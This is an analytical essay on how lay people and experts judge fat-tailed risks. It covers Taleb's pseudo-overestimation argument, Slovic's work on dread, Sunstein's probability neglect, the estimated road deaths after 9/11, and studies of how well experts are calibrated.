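Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills more than 1,000 people. Multiplying the probability by the 1,000-death threshold gives an expected loss of 1 death a year. But if the sizes of such epidemics follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1, those above the threshold kill 11,000 people on average, and the expected loss is 11 deaths a year. A person whose worry matches that loss may answer 11 in 1,000 if a researcher lets her express it only as the probability of an epidemic. The researcher will record an elevenfold overestimate, although she judged the expected loss correctly. Taleb calls this "pseudo-overestimation".

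He suspects that something like this happened in the surveys of causes of death. He writes that floods, tornadoes and botulism are mostly fat-tailed, with severe consequences that people "might have incorporated in the probability". He disagrees with psychologists who blame people for misjudging deaths from botulism. He thinks the fault lies in the experiment, because "people do not necessarily separate probabilities from payoffs".

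The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to size. If the ten-thousandth casualty adds more harm than the first, perhaps because the hospitals are already full, the gap is even larger. Taleb also argues that some errors are worth making, since mistaking a stone for a bear is better than the reverse. This is a good reason to act as if a danger were more likely than it is, but it doesn't make the higher estimate accurate.

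### Why doubt about an estimate fattens the tail

Taleb has a separate argument that the probabilities themselves should be higher than they look. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, imagine someone who estimates an event's probability as exactly zero. The estimate could be wrong, and a probability can't be below zero, so any error means the true probability is higher.

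The argument needs another step for probabilities above zero. If a risk estimated at 2% is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the average is still 2%. But people usually derive the probability of an extreme event from a model, and small errors in the model have lopsided effects on the tail. In *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, Taleb (2012) considers how likely a Gaussian quantity with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 is to exceed 6. He then supposes that the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8. Its average is unchanged, but the chance of exceeding 6 becomes about seven times higher, because the larger standard deviation adds far more probability than the smaller one removes. Repeating the calculation with a lower and a higher threshold shows that the effect is larger for rarer events.

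| Threshold | Chance if the standard deviation is 1.5 | Chance if it is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 37 | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 7 times |
| 9 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 7 million | 145 times |

The 20% error is itself an estimate and could be wrong, as could the estimate of that error, and so on. Taleb and Cirillo add these layers one at a time. With a 10% error at each of five layers, a Gaussian quantity becomes 2.7 times as likely to exceed three standard deviations and 146 times as likely to exceed five. (Their table lists these figures under an error rate of 1%, but the labels on their two tables appear to be swapped, because only a 10% rate reproduces the figures.) If the error rate never shrinks, the variance grows without limit as layers are added.

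How much this matters depends on how quickly the errors shrink from one layer to the next, which has to be assumed because nobody can check it. If an initial error of 20% shrinks by a tenth at each layer, the variance ends up only 23% higher, although the extremes still become much more likely. Taleb and Cirillo accept that an analyst may stop after a few layers, as long as the analyst admits that the stopping point is a choice.

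As a defense of the public, this argument has an advantage over the ratio α/(α − 1), because its correction grows as the event becomes rarer. A person who distrusted all official estimates equally would be right to raise the smallest probabilities most. But this applies to the probability of an extreme event, and the Oregon surveys asked about yearly deaths. In the Gaussian model, doubt about the spread doesn't change the average, so it gives a person estimating average deaths no reason to adjust the answer.

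When outcomes follow a power law, uncertainty about the exponent raises the expected average. If the exponent is 1.2, outcomes above a threshold average 6 times the threshold. If it is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3, they average about 7.7 times the threshold, an increase of 28%. Around an exponent of 1.5, the same uncertainty (1.4 or 1.6) adds less than 3%. So adjusting for this uncertainty makes a substantial difference only for hazards whose tails are already very fat. The adjustment is also largest where records are short or missing, as with nuclear power in the 1970s, and smallest for causes of death that officials have counted for decades.

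Doubt doesn't raise every small probability. Taleb shows that when a Gaussian distribution's tails get fatter but its variance stays the same, outcomes more than one standard deviation from the average become less common, while the most extreme ones become more common. Someone who responded to fat tails by raising the odds of every unusual event would overestimate the moderately unusual ones.

### How well this fits the survey answers

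The ratio fits poorly with the questions Lichtenstein and colleagues asked, which were about how many people die from each cause in a year. That number already counts a flood that kills 200 people as 200 deaths, so the average toll is itself an expected loss. In the epidemic example, the right answer to "how many people a year die in these epidemics?" is 11, and a respondent who multiplied by 11 again would be counting size twice. The right answers to the paired comparisons also depend only on average tolls.

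One reply is that respondents may not have answered the question as the researchers meant it. Someone who has no idea how many people die of botulism may give a number to express alarm. That number would still be wrong as an estimate of deaths, and whether it correctly answers some other question depends on what the respondent was thinking.

Official tolls may understate the average toll of a fat-tailed hazard, because most short records miss its worst years. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* includes a study by Cirillo and Taleb of armed conflicts with at least 10,000 casualties, with the figures rescaled to today's population. The recorded conflicts averaged 9.1 million casualties, but the fitted tail implied an average of 31 million, or 3.4 times as many. If the fitted tail is correct, someone who guessed three times the recorded average would have seemed to be exaggerating the risk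 but would have been nearly right.

This defence does not assume that respondents misunderstood the question, so it is more useful to Taleb than the ratio he relies on. But it applies only to hazards whose death tolls vary enormously. Deaths from stroke or diabetes change little from year to year, and Lichtenstein and colleagues left out the causes that fluctuated most. Of the causes they kept, the defence best fits floods and tornadoes.

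The size of the errors is another difficulty. Justifying an overestimate by a factor of r requires an exponent of r/(r − 1), which is about 1.11 for a tenfold overestimate. The next table shows the exponent needed to justify each of the Oregon students' average estimates, assuming for the sake of argument that the ratio applies to death tolls.

| Cause | Estimate as a multiple of the statistical toll (group given road deaths; group given electrocutions) | Exponent needed to justify it |
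|---|---|---|
| Flood | 4.2; 3.1 | 1.31; 1.49 |
| Measles | 66; 17 | 1.02; 1.06 |
| Botulism | 190; 44 | 1.01; 1.02 |
| Lightning | 1.2; 0.6 | 6.1; none |
| Homicide | 0.4; 0.2 | none; none |

The exponents for floods are within the range of real fat-tailed quantities, but those for botulism are not believable. Outbreaks that kill more than ten people would have to kill 1,900 on average to justify the higher estimate. Taleb counts botulism among the fat-tailed causes, but it is a form of food poisoning and doesn't spread from person to person, so his argument about Ebola doesn't apply to it. In his favour, a single contaminated product could poison many people at once, and a record of two deaths a year is too small to rule that out.

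Taleb could also point out that some hazards have even lower exponents, such as Clauset and colleagues' 0.53 for wars, at which the formula gives no finite ratio. But if any estimate of the average, however high, can be defended this way, the formula can't show that the public's estimate is good.

Even with plausible exponents, the ratio would produce the wrong pattern of errors. For a given α, it is the same at every level of rarity (see the table of Taleb's ratios), so a person who replaced every probability with an expected loss would multiply them all by the same number. On a logarithmic graph, that moves the whole line up without flattening it. With thin tails, the ratio shrinks as events become rarer. And because it never falls below 1, it can't explain why people estimate deaths from stroke at a twentieth of the true figure or less.

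Defenders of the argument can reply that exponents differ between hazards. If the rare causes on the list tend to have fatter tails than the common ones, people who allowed for this would raise their estimates of the rare causes more, and poor memory could explain why they underestimated the common ones. This may partly explain the overestimates for floods and tornadoes, but people also overestimated deaths from vitamin poisoning, which doesn't come in epidemics or disasters. Anchoring and the impossibility of guessing below zero can explain that error without fat tails.

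Taleb's "corrected probability", the original probability multiplied by the ratio, can also exceed 1. With an exponent of 1.1 and a threshold that outcomes exceed one time in ten, it is 1.1. Taleb marks this figure "(sic)" and says that such absurd results can arise when the distribution is grossly misspecified. But the arithmetic is correct for that distribution, and the figure makes sense as an expected loss measured in multiples of K, though not as a probability. Taleb's mathematics therefore stands, but this limits how far one can use the result to defend the public. A person who believes that an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance has an 11 in 1,000 chance is wrong about how often it will happen. If she buys a bet that pays a fixed sum when it does, she will pay eleven times what the bet is worth.

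Taleb concedes that people can overestimate a probability and still underestimate the expected loss, which is the most damaging point against the claim that the public judges tail risk well. In his example, a few observers early in the twentieth century saw that the great powers of Europe might go to war, but almost no one foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people. If people usually underestimate the size of losses by that much, their inflated probabilities only partly make up for it, and they still underestimate tail risk.

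The concession also weakens the psychologists' case, as Taleb can fairly point out. Evidence that people overestimate how often floods happen does not show that they would pay too much for flood insurance. Neither side can calculate an expected loss from a probability without knowing how large people believe the loss would be.

### What evidence would decide the matter

The derivation doesn't favour lay people over experts. A specialist who correctly puts the chance of a large epidemic at 1 in 1,000 and its average size at 11,000 deaths can multiply the two to get the expected deaths. Taleb points out that his ratio is closely related to expected shortfall, which finance professionals use as a standard measure of the average loss beyond a threshold.

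He answers that professionals misuse such tools. By his account, banks multiplied each borrower's probability of default by a loss calculated as if the collateral would keep its normal value. After the mass foreclosures of 2007, most collateral fell to about a third of that value. This is a fair criticism of banks, but he offers no evidence that their customers estimated the losses any better.

Very fat tails also give reason to doubt that anyone judges expected losses accurately. In Taleb's example, a quantity has a 2% chance of exceeding 24.2. Lowering the tail exponent from about 1.23 to 1.01 doubles that chance to 4% but multiplies the expected loss above the threshold by 37. An expert who was wrong about the probability by a factor of two could therefore be wrong about the loss by a factor of 37. This is a strong argument against relying on expert probabilities, but lay people have to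 judge the same quantity with less information.

A survey could test Taleb's conjecture that people fold the size of a disaster into their estimates of its probability. If he is right, people should overestimate most for the hazards with the fattest tails, and their overestimates should shrink when a researcher asks them separately how often a disaster happens and how many people it kills. Multiplying each person's two answers should then give something close to the true expected loss. To test the bolder claim that lay people judge tail risks better than experts, the researcher would have to ask experts the same two questions and score both groups the same way.

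The Oregon data weakly support the first of these predictions, because causes that kill several people at once tended to lie above the curve. But causes that the local newspaper often reported also tended to lie above it, and tornadoes belonged to both groups. Later researchers have asked householders to estimate both the probability of a flood and the damage it would cause, so their answers can be used to check whether errors in the two estimates cancel.

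## Dread and catastrophic potential in public judgements of risk

Taleb suspects that people mix the size of a disaster into their estimates of its probability. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues defend the public differently, arguing that lay people use the word "risk" to mean more than the average number of deaths per year. Lay people also include a hazard's catastrophic potential, meaning its capacity to kill many people at once, and factors such as whether the people exposed chose the danger and can control it. Someone who rates nuclear power as riskier than surgery may therefore still know that surgery kills more people.

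Slovic and colleagues illustrate what averages leave out with one calculation that each takeoff or landing in an airliner shortens a passenger's life expectancy by 15 minutes. In practice, almost all passengers lose nothing and a few lose decades. Lung cancer patients considering surgery likewise worried about dying during the operation as much as about its effect on their life expectancy.

### Ratings of thirty hazards

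Most of the early evidence for this view comes from *Rating the Risks*. Its participants were members of the League of Women Voters, university students, members of the Active Club (business and professional people who do community service) and 15 experts. They judged the risk of dying from each of thirty activities and technologies, for American society as a whole. Each person ranked the thirty, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant an item was twenty times as risky as the safest one.

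League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the Active Club put it eighth. The experts considered nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky than the lay groups did, but ranked electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays higher.

The researchers found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.92 with these estimates, compared with 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring the correlations shows that yearly deaths could account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25 to 38% in the lay groups' ratings.

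All four groups also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, familiar, controllable, dreaded and catastrophic each one was. The experts largely agreed with everyone else on these ratings, and nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. But the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, while the lay ratings closely followed dread and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal. So the groups disagreed more about whether these characteristics should count as risk than about how nuclear power rated on them.

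Fear of radiation can't fully explain the dread of nuclear power, because participants rated X-rays as more familiar and less dreaded. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons. They also describe an engineer who explains how unlikely each possible leak from a waste store is, after which the audience thinks they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

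Correlations between group averages don't show that dread caused the high risk ratings. A person who already opposed nuclear power might have rated it badly on every scale.

### How bad a disastrous year would be

One part of the study came close to measuring beliefs about the tail itself. Lay participants estimated how many people each hazard would kill if the next year were average. They then gave a "disaster multiplier", which was how many times as many people would die if the next year were disastrous. Multiplying the two answers gives each participant's expected toll in a disastrous year. The multiplier is 100 for the invented hazard B, which kills 10 people a year on average and 1,000 in its once-a-century disaster, and 1 for hazard A, which kills 10 people every year.

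This is among the most direct early evidence on how lay people see the shape of a distribution, because someone who misjudges every toll by the same factor will still give the right multiplier. The Oregon experiments had included no comparable question.

Disasters played only a small part in people's answers for most of the thirty hazards, but nuclear power was a major exception. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than 25% expected 100,000 or more. These expectations appeared to explain much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high risk ratings and the few deaths people expected from it in an average year. The researchers could predict the risk ratings of the League and the students almost perfectly from the two death estimates and the ratings of dread and lethality, with a correlation of 0.95.

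So these lay people distinguished hazards with steady tolls from one whose toll might suddenly jump, which supports Taleb's view that the public has some sense of distributions. It is harder to say whether they got the size of the jump right. *Rating the Risks* contrasts their answers with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 government assessment, which concluded that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. The study put the odds against such an accident in the next year at about 2,000,000 to 1, assuming 100 reactors. An answer of 100,000 deaths is about thirty times the study's figure.

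But the two figures don't measure the same thing. Prompt deaths exclude later cancers, which respondents may have included. Respondents also weren't told how rare a "disastrous" year was, so one person could imagine the worst year in ten and another the worst year conceivable. Without a frequency, nobody can convert a multiplier into a tail exponent. If a respondent took "average year" to mean a typical one, the figure for hazard B would be zero deaths, and no multiplier could turn that into 1,000. The contrast also can't show whether the 15 experts would have given better multipliers, because the benchmark was an official calculation.

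### The record of reactor accidents

People who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s told researchers that a serious reactor accident was likely within their lifetimes and could kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. They were right to expect serious accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan melted down in 2011. The immediate deaths were far fewer than opponents had feared, and Three Mile Island caused none. About 30 people died from the explosion or acute radiation sickness within months of the Chernobyl accident, about a hundredth of the deaths in the Reactor Safety Study's worst case.

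Estimates of the later deaths from Chernobyl vary widely, and campaigners on each side choose the ones that suit them. Common Dreams' *Don't Be Fooled* (2010), an anti-nuclear opinion piece, cites a United Nations prediction of about 4,000 eventual deaths among 600,000 people in the affected area, and a figure of 125,000 from Ukraine's health minister. *World Energy Related Disasters Loss of Life DATA*, on a pro-nuclear website, cites a later United Nations figure of 9,000. It criticises Greenpeace's figure of 200,000, which it says attributes all deaths from disease in the region to the accident.

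Scientists have to calculate the death toll from estimated doses, because doctors can't tell which cancers radiation caused and counting deaths wouldn't settle it. If a fifth of those 600,000 people would have died of cancer anyway, the predicted 4,000 deaths would add only about 3% to a total of 120,000. The calculated toll depends heavily on how scientists treat very small doses. An extra 1 in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer for each of 500 million people would mean 5,000 more deaths, but there would be none if doses that small are harmless.

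How accurate the 1970s respondents were depends on the estimate of Chernobyl's death toll. If Chernobyl counts as a disastrous year and killed 4,000 people, almost 40% of them expected more than twice as many deaths as occurred. If it killed 125,000, those who answered 100,000 were close. The comparison is imperfect in either case, because the respondents were thinking of the United States, which has had no comparable accident, and Chernobyl's reactor was of a different design from American ones. On the lower estimates, though, opponents of nuclear power were roughly right about how often serious accidents would happen and much too pessimistic about how many people those accidents would kill. Taleb describes the opposite pattern, in which people overestimate a disaster's probability and underestimate its size.

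Measuring accidents by their cost avoids the argument over cancers. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) analysed 216 nuclear accidents and incidents this way. With 388 reactors running, it estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, or roughly 0.5 to 1.1% a year. People who feared rare, ruinous nuclear accidents therefore had reason to worry about the financial cost, even if they mostly feared deaths.

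### Neglect of probability, or a wider idea of risk

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a much less favourable view of dread. He argues that when people feel strong emotions, they concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. A cautious person might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, but someone who would pay the same to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance is hardly considering the probability. Experimenters have since found similar behaviour when dangers are described vividly. In one experiment, a tenfold change in the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water did not change how much people would pay to remove it.

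Sunstein rejects the idea that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" superior to that of experts. He accepts that lay people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts ignore, but he objects when people treat a 1% chance of a disaster almost as if it were a 99% chance. Experts have to take probability into account because they mostly count expected deaths. He also thinks that people can be made to notice probability when ignoring it would place a heavy burden on them, and cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing than others to pay or queue for protection against unlikely air disasters.

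The ratings of the thirty hazards fit both Sunstein's account and Slovic's. The combination of answers that predicted lay ratings so well included the toll of a disastrous year but not how likely such a year was. Lay people would produce that result whether they sensibly gave extra weight to catastrophes or forgot that catastrophes are rare. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the probability of a disaster while keeping its size the same, as in the arsenic experiment.

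In a footnote, Sunstein makes a large exception for uncertainty, where people can't assign probabilities as they can with risk. He allows that under uncertainty people "might do well to focus on the worst case". Nuclear power in the 1970s had no long record of accidents, and specialists disagreed about whether anyone could calculate such small probabilities. Many fat-tailed hazards are in the same position. His criticism is therefore strongest for dangers with good statistics, such as ordinary air travel, and weakest for the hazards that matter most to Taleb's argument. But people can't use the worst-case rule to decide how much to spend, because they can imagine a worst case for almost anything, including the alternatives to nuclear power.

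Slovic also replied to Sunstein jointly with the law professor Dan Kahan. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that views about how society should be run pervade both lay and expert judgements of risk. They think a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing public fears as products of limited reasoning. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that expert cost-benefit analysis detaches the law from ordinary people's views of a good society. They concede that this may also be the best argument for Sunstein's programme, since keeping conflicts over those views out of regulation could protect the law from divisive and illiberal politics.

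This defence differs from the claim that lay people notice catastrophic potential. Catastrophic potential is a fact about a hazard, so someone who notices it knows something about the shape of the distribution of possible harms. Values can justify refusing a risk that other people would accept, but they can't make an estimate of its probability accurate. If people with opposite political outlooks give very different chances of a meltdown at the same plant, at most one group can be close to the truth. Kahan and Slovic's argument is relevant to who should decide about dangerous technologies, but it isn't a reason to expect the public to be better calibrated than experts.

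### Driving instead of flying

Terrorism has become the standard example of harmful dread. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that people often worry more about terrorist attacks than about statistically larger everyday risks. In the best-known estimate of the harm, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) calculated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that about 1,595 Americans died on the roads trying to avoid the risk of flying in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

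Air travel fell by 20% in October 2001, 17% in November and 12% in December, compared with the same months of 2000. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked for evidence of this in the traffic figures. Each figure in the table is the change from the same period a year earlier.

| Period | Miles driven, all roads | Miles driven, rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
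| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

If people had driven instead of flying, one would expect the early jump on rural interstates, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. Gigerenzer then compared fatal crashes with the monthly averages for 1996 to 2000, after allowing for a rise of nine a month earlier in 2001. He found 317 extra fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the next nine months, or 1,505 in all. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that gives 1,595 deaths.

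The excess averages about 125 crashes a month, only slightly more than a typical month's largest departure from the average in the previous five years (about 115). It is convincing because all twelve months were above the average. But neighbouring months share the same economy and long-term trends, so they aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence. Gigerenzer stresses that a study without an experiment can't rule out every other explanation. The traffic figures also fit his account less well from April 2002 onwards, when driving grew more slowly on rural interstates than on roads in general.

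*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes the dispute that followed. In 2009, Su and colleagues pointed out that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so a rise of about 2.9% in late 2001 was normal. They found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths. Road deaths and traffic citations involving alcohol or drugs did rise in the Northeast, where the attacks had happened. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

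Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant in the last months of 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose most where people had more highways or more cars, and deaths rose with the extra driving, not with closeness to New York. This is good evidence against stress as the main cause. However, both sides analysed the end of 2001, which accounts for only about a fifth of Gigerenzer's extra crashes. The evidence that some people died because they avoided flying is fairly strong, but the figure of 1,595 deaths is much less secure.

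Attacks elsewhere had different effects. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and road deaths fell. Ayton and colleagues studied London after the bombings of July 2005. Over the next nine months, passengers made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected from past trends, and a survey on main roads counted 10.6% more cyclists. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists than expected (15.4%) were injured or killed, while car casualties did not rise. Few people in central London could easily switch to driving, but many could switch to cycling, which caused about sixteen times as many deaths per trip as the underground.

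Catastrophic potential is a poor reason to drive instead of fly. A plane crash is worse for society when more people are on board, but the other deaths don't make a passenger's own death any worse, so someone choosing how to travel should compare the probability of dying. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that a nonstop flight carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles. Replacing a flight with a 600-mile drive therefore multiplied the risk by about fifty. Nobody knew in October 2001 whether more attacks were coming, but they would have had to make flying about fifty times as deadly for that drive to be safer. Slovic didn't defend the choice either. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reported his comment that Gigerenzer might have found an extreme example of people relying on emotion when they estimate risk.

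The road deaths show that dread can lead people into greater danger, but they don't show how accurately the drivers judged the risks. Sunstein notes that some people refuse to fly even though they accept that the danger is tiny, because they don't want to spend the flight feeling afraid. These people give a crash a large decision weight without overestimating its probability. Others may have driven to avoid the new security queues.

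### Whether experts judge risk differently

The belief that experts equate risk with yearly deaths, while the public sees it more broadly, is based on very few experts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, trace it to the 15 experts in *Rating the Risks*. They doubt that these people could have had specialist knowledge of hazards as different as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made a similar criticism in *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception: An Urban Legend in Risk Research* (2002), objecting that researchers had generalised about experts from one small group who were mostly judging matters outside their own fields.

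In the original study, the 15 experts gave 26 of the 30 hazards higher risk scores than any lay group did, but in most later studies, including surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists, experts saw less risk than the public. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Everyone gave 10 to the hazard they considered safest, so a higher score for another hazard meant only that a person saw a larger gap between it and the safest one. The experts used a much wider range of numbers, as you would expect if they were thinking of death tolls, which run from a handful to many thousands.

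Rowe and Wright argue that the later studies also have a weakness, because the experts and the lay groups differed in social and demographic ways that are related to how people judge risk. For example, if men tend to rate hazards lower than women do, and most of the experts are men, the experts will rate hazards lower even if their training makes no difference. Two of the nine studies in the review found little disagreement between experts and lay people. In one, managers and lay people gave similar judgements of dangers in North Sea oil and gas production. In the other, students' ratings of the political riskiness of countries closely matched those of professional analysts.

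Few of these studies measured accuracy, so they can't show that experts and lay people are equally accurate either. Wright and colleagues did measure it, comparing life insurance underwriters with students. When participants compared pairs of causes of death, the underwriters estimated significantly better how many times more likely one was to kill than the other. When participants estimated each cause directly, the students did no worse. Both groups underestimated the differences between common and rare causes, so the pattern that Lichtenstein and colleagues found in lay estimates also appears among professionals who assess the risk of death.

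Wright, Bolger and Rowe think the explanation is how underwriters learn. Insurers grade trainees by comparing their judgements with those of senior colleagues, not with actual deaths. A bad judgement may not be exposed until a policyholder dies twenty years into a 25-year policy. They suggest that specialists in the nuclear industry may get no feedback at all on their judgements about major accidents.

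## How well experts judge extremes

If specialists rarely find out whether their judgements about major accidents were right, those judgements could stay badly wrong for decades. Researchers have therefore measured how often experts' ranges for uncertain quantities contained the true values, once those values were known. An expert whose ranges are too narrow has given extreme outcomes too little probability.

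### Ranges that were too narrow

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) compared physicists' measurements with later, more precise ones. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) compared forecasts of American energy use with actual use. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) studied finance executives' forecasts of share returns. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) includes 20 ice-sheet experts' answers to 16 questions from their own field.

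| Experts and subject | Share of true values the ranges should have contained | Share they did contain |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, fundamental constants | 98% | about 60 to 90% |
| US government forecasters, energy use in 1990 | 68% (assumed) | about 30% |
| Finance executives, share returns over the next year | 80% | 36% |
| Ice-sheet experts, questions from their field | 90% | 54 to 60% |

Physicists report a measurement with a margin of error, usually one standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, a later, more accurate value should lie more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one only 2% of the time. Henrion and Fischhoff found that this happened about 10 to 40% of the time, according to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999). Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by three standard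 deviations because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. In particle physics, six measurements of one quantity agreed reasonably well before 1973, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

For tail risk, the size of surprises matters as much as their number. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and laboratory testing with other measurements of the same quantities. If the errors followed a bell curve, two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about once in 1.8 million comparisons. Differences that large occurred in 7.8% of comparisons for fundamental constants and 2% in medical research. The disagreements had power-law tails, with an exponent of about 1.8 for the constants, so the experts' errors were fat-tailed. Much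 of the constants' fat tail came from Newton's gravitational constant, which is hard to measure. Without it the exponent rises to 3.2, still far from a bell curve.

Physicists can't allow for a source of error that nobody has thought of. For five years, no one at a large particle collider near Geneva suspected that electric trains were disturbing its magnets. There is little reason to think that modern scientists avoid this problem. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) points out that the astronomers who measured the universe's expansion in the 1970s were presumably just as sure of their error margins as astronomers are now.

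The evidence on energy forecasts depends on an assumption about what the forecasters' ranges meant. They published a low, central and high figure for each of more than 170 parts of the energy sector, but didn't say how likely the truth was to fall between the low and the high. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, assumes they meant 68%. He and his colleagues left out the quarter or so of cases whose errors were too large to blame on uncertain inputs, and fitted a curve to the rest. The curve implies that about 70% of the remaining outcomes fell outside the range. About 15% were more than five times as far from the central figure as the low or high figure was.

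If the forecasters meant the low and high figures only as scenarios, calling them overconfident is unfair, although anyone who planned for that range would have been just as surprised. Forecasts made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were narrower, so outcomes fell outside them about as often.

Ben-David and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking for probabilities. In 40 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2011, they collected 13,346 forecasts, mostly from chief financial officers of American companies. Each respondent gave one return that they thought the S&P 500 share index had only a 1 in 10 chance of falling below, and another that they thought it had only a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. The two figures were 14.5 percentage points apart on average. The corresponding gap in actual returns from 1950 to 2011 was 42.2 points.

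The executives' low figure averaged −2.7%, but the index had lost at least 13.4% in one year out of ten. On a bell curve based on their average answers, a year that bad would come once in several thousand years. Their ranges were least accurate when investors expected above-median volatility. In those periods, only 23% of returns fell inside the ranges, and 41% fell below the low figure.

The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same return. The evidence covers only ten years of one stock market, with a crash in the middle. But even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, the executives' ranges contained only 59% of returns. Over the full ten years, 30.5% of returns fell below their ranges and 33.2% above, so the executives underestimated booms as much as crashes and were not simply too optimistic.

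These executives are experts in running a company's finances, not in predicting the stock market, and their central forecasts had no predictive power. An expert who knows that he can't predict the market should still give a wide range, but only 3.4% gave one as wide as the historical gap. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Bendavid and colleagues followed individual executives and found that they widened their ranges considerably after a miss, but the ranges remained far too narrow.

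### Testing experts before relying on them

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method to identify which experts know the limits of their knowledge. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows or will soon learn the answers. For each quantity, they give a median, a value with a 5% chance of being too high and a value with a 5% chance of being too low. The analyst then scores each expert's statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. Experts with a higher product of the two scores get more weight in the combined forecast.

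*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. For about three quarters of the experts, a standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were calibrated. Nane and Cooke plotted 6,761 of these forecasts and found that the true values were concentrated near or beyond the ends of the experts' ranges.

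Some experts were much better than others. In the ice-sheet study, a calibrated expert's 90% ranges should have contained about 14 of the 16 true values. One expert's ranges contained 14 or 15, and another's only 3 or 4 (the published figures are rounded, so the exact counts are uncertain). To check whether such differences were luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would have produced that result in two or three.

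Giving the better experts more weight improved the forecasts by narrowing their ranges. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecast had a better overall score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. On statistical accuracy alone, however, equal weights did slightly better, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The weights are therefore of little help to someone mainly worried about extremes.

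Equal weights did well even though most of the individual experts were overconfident, because pooling their probabilities preserves their disagreements. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a forecast that stretches from 0 to 11. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the ends of the ranges a common and rather severe mistake.

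Pooling can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. On two of the 16 ice-sheet questions, the true value lay on average at about the 94th percentile of the experts' forecasts, so nearly everyone had guessed too low. The method also requires test questions that resemble the real one. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, note that analysts can't use past estimates to correct experts' biases when few or none exist. An expert who does well on measurable questions about ice sheets may still misjudge a collapse that nobody has seen.

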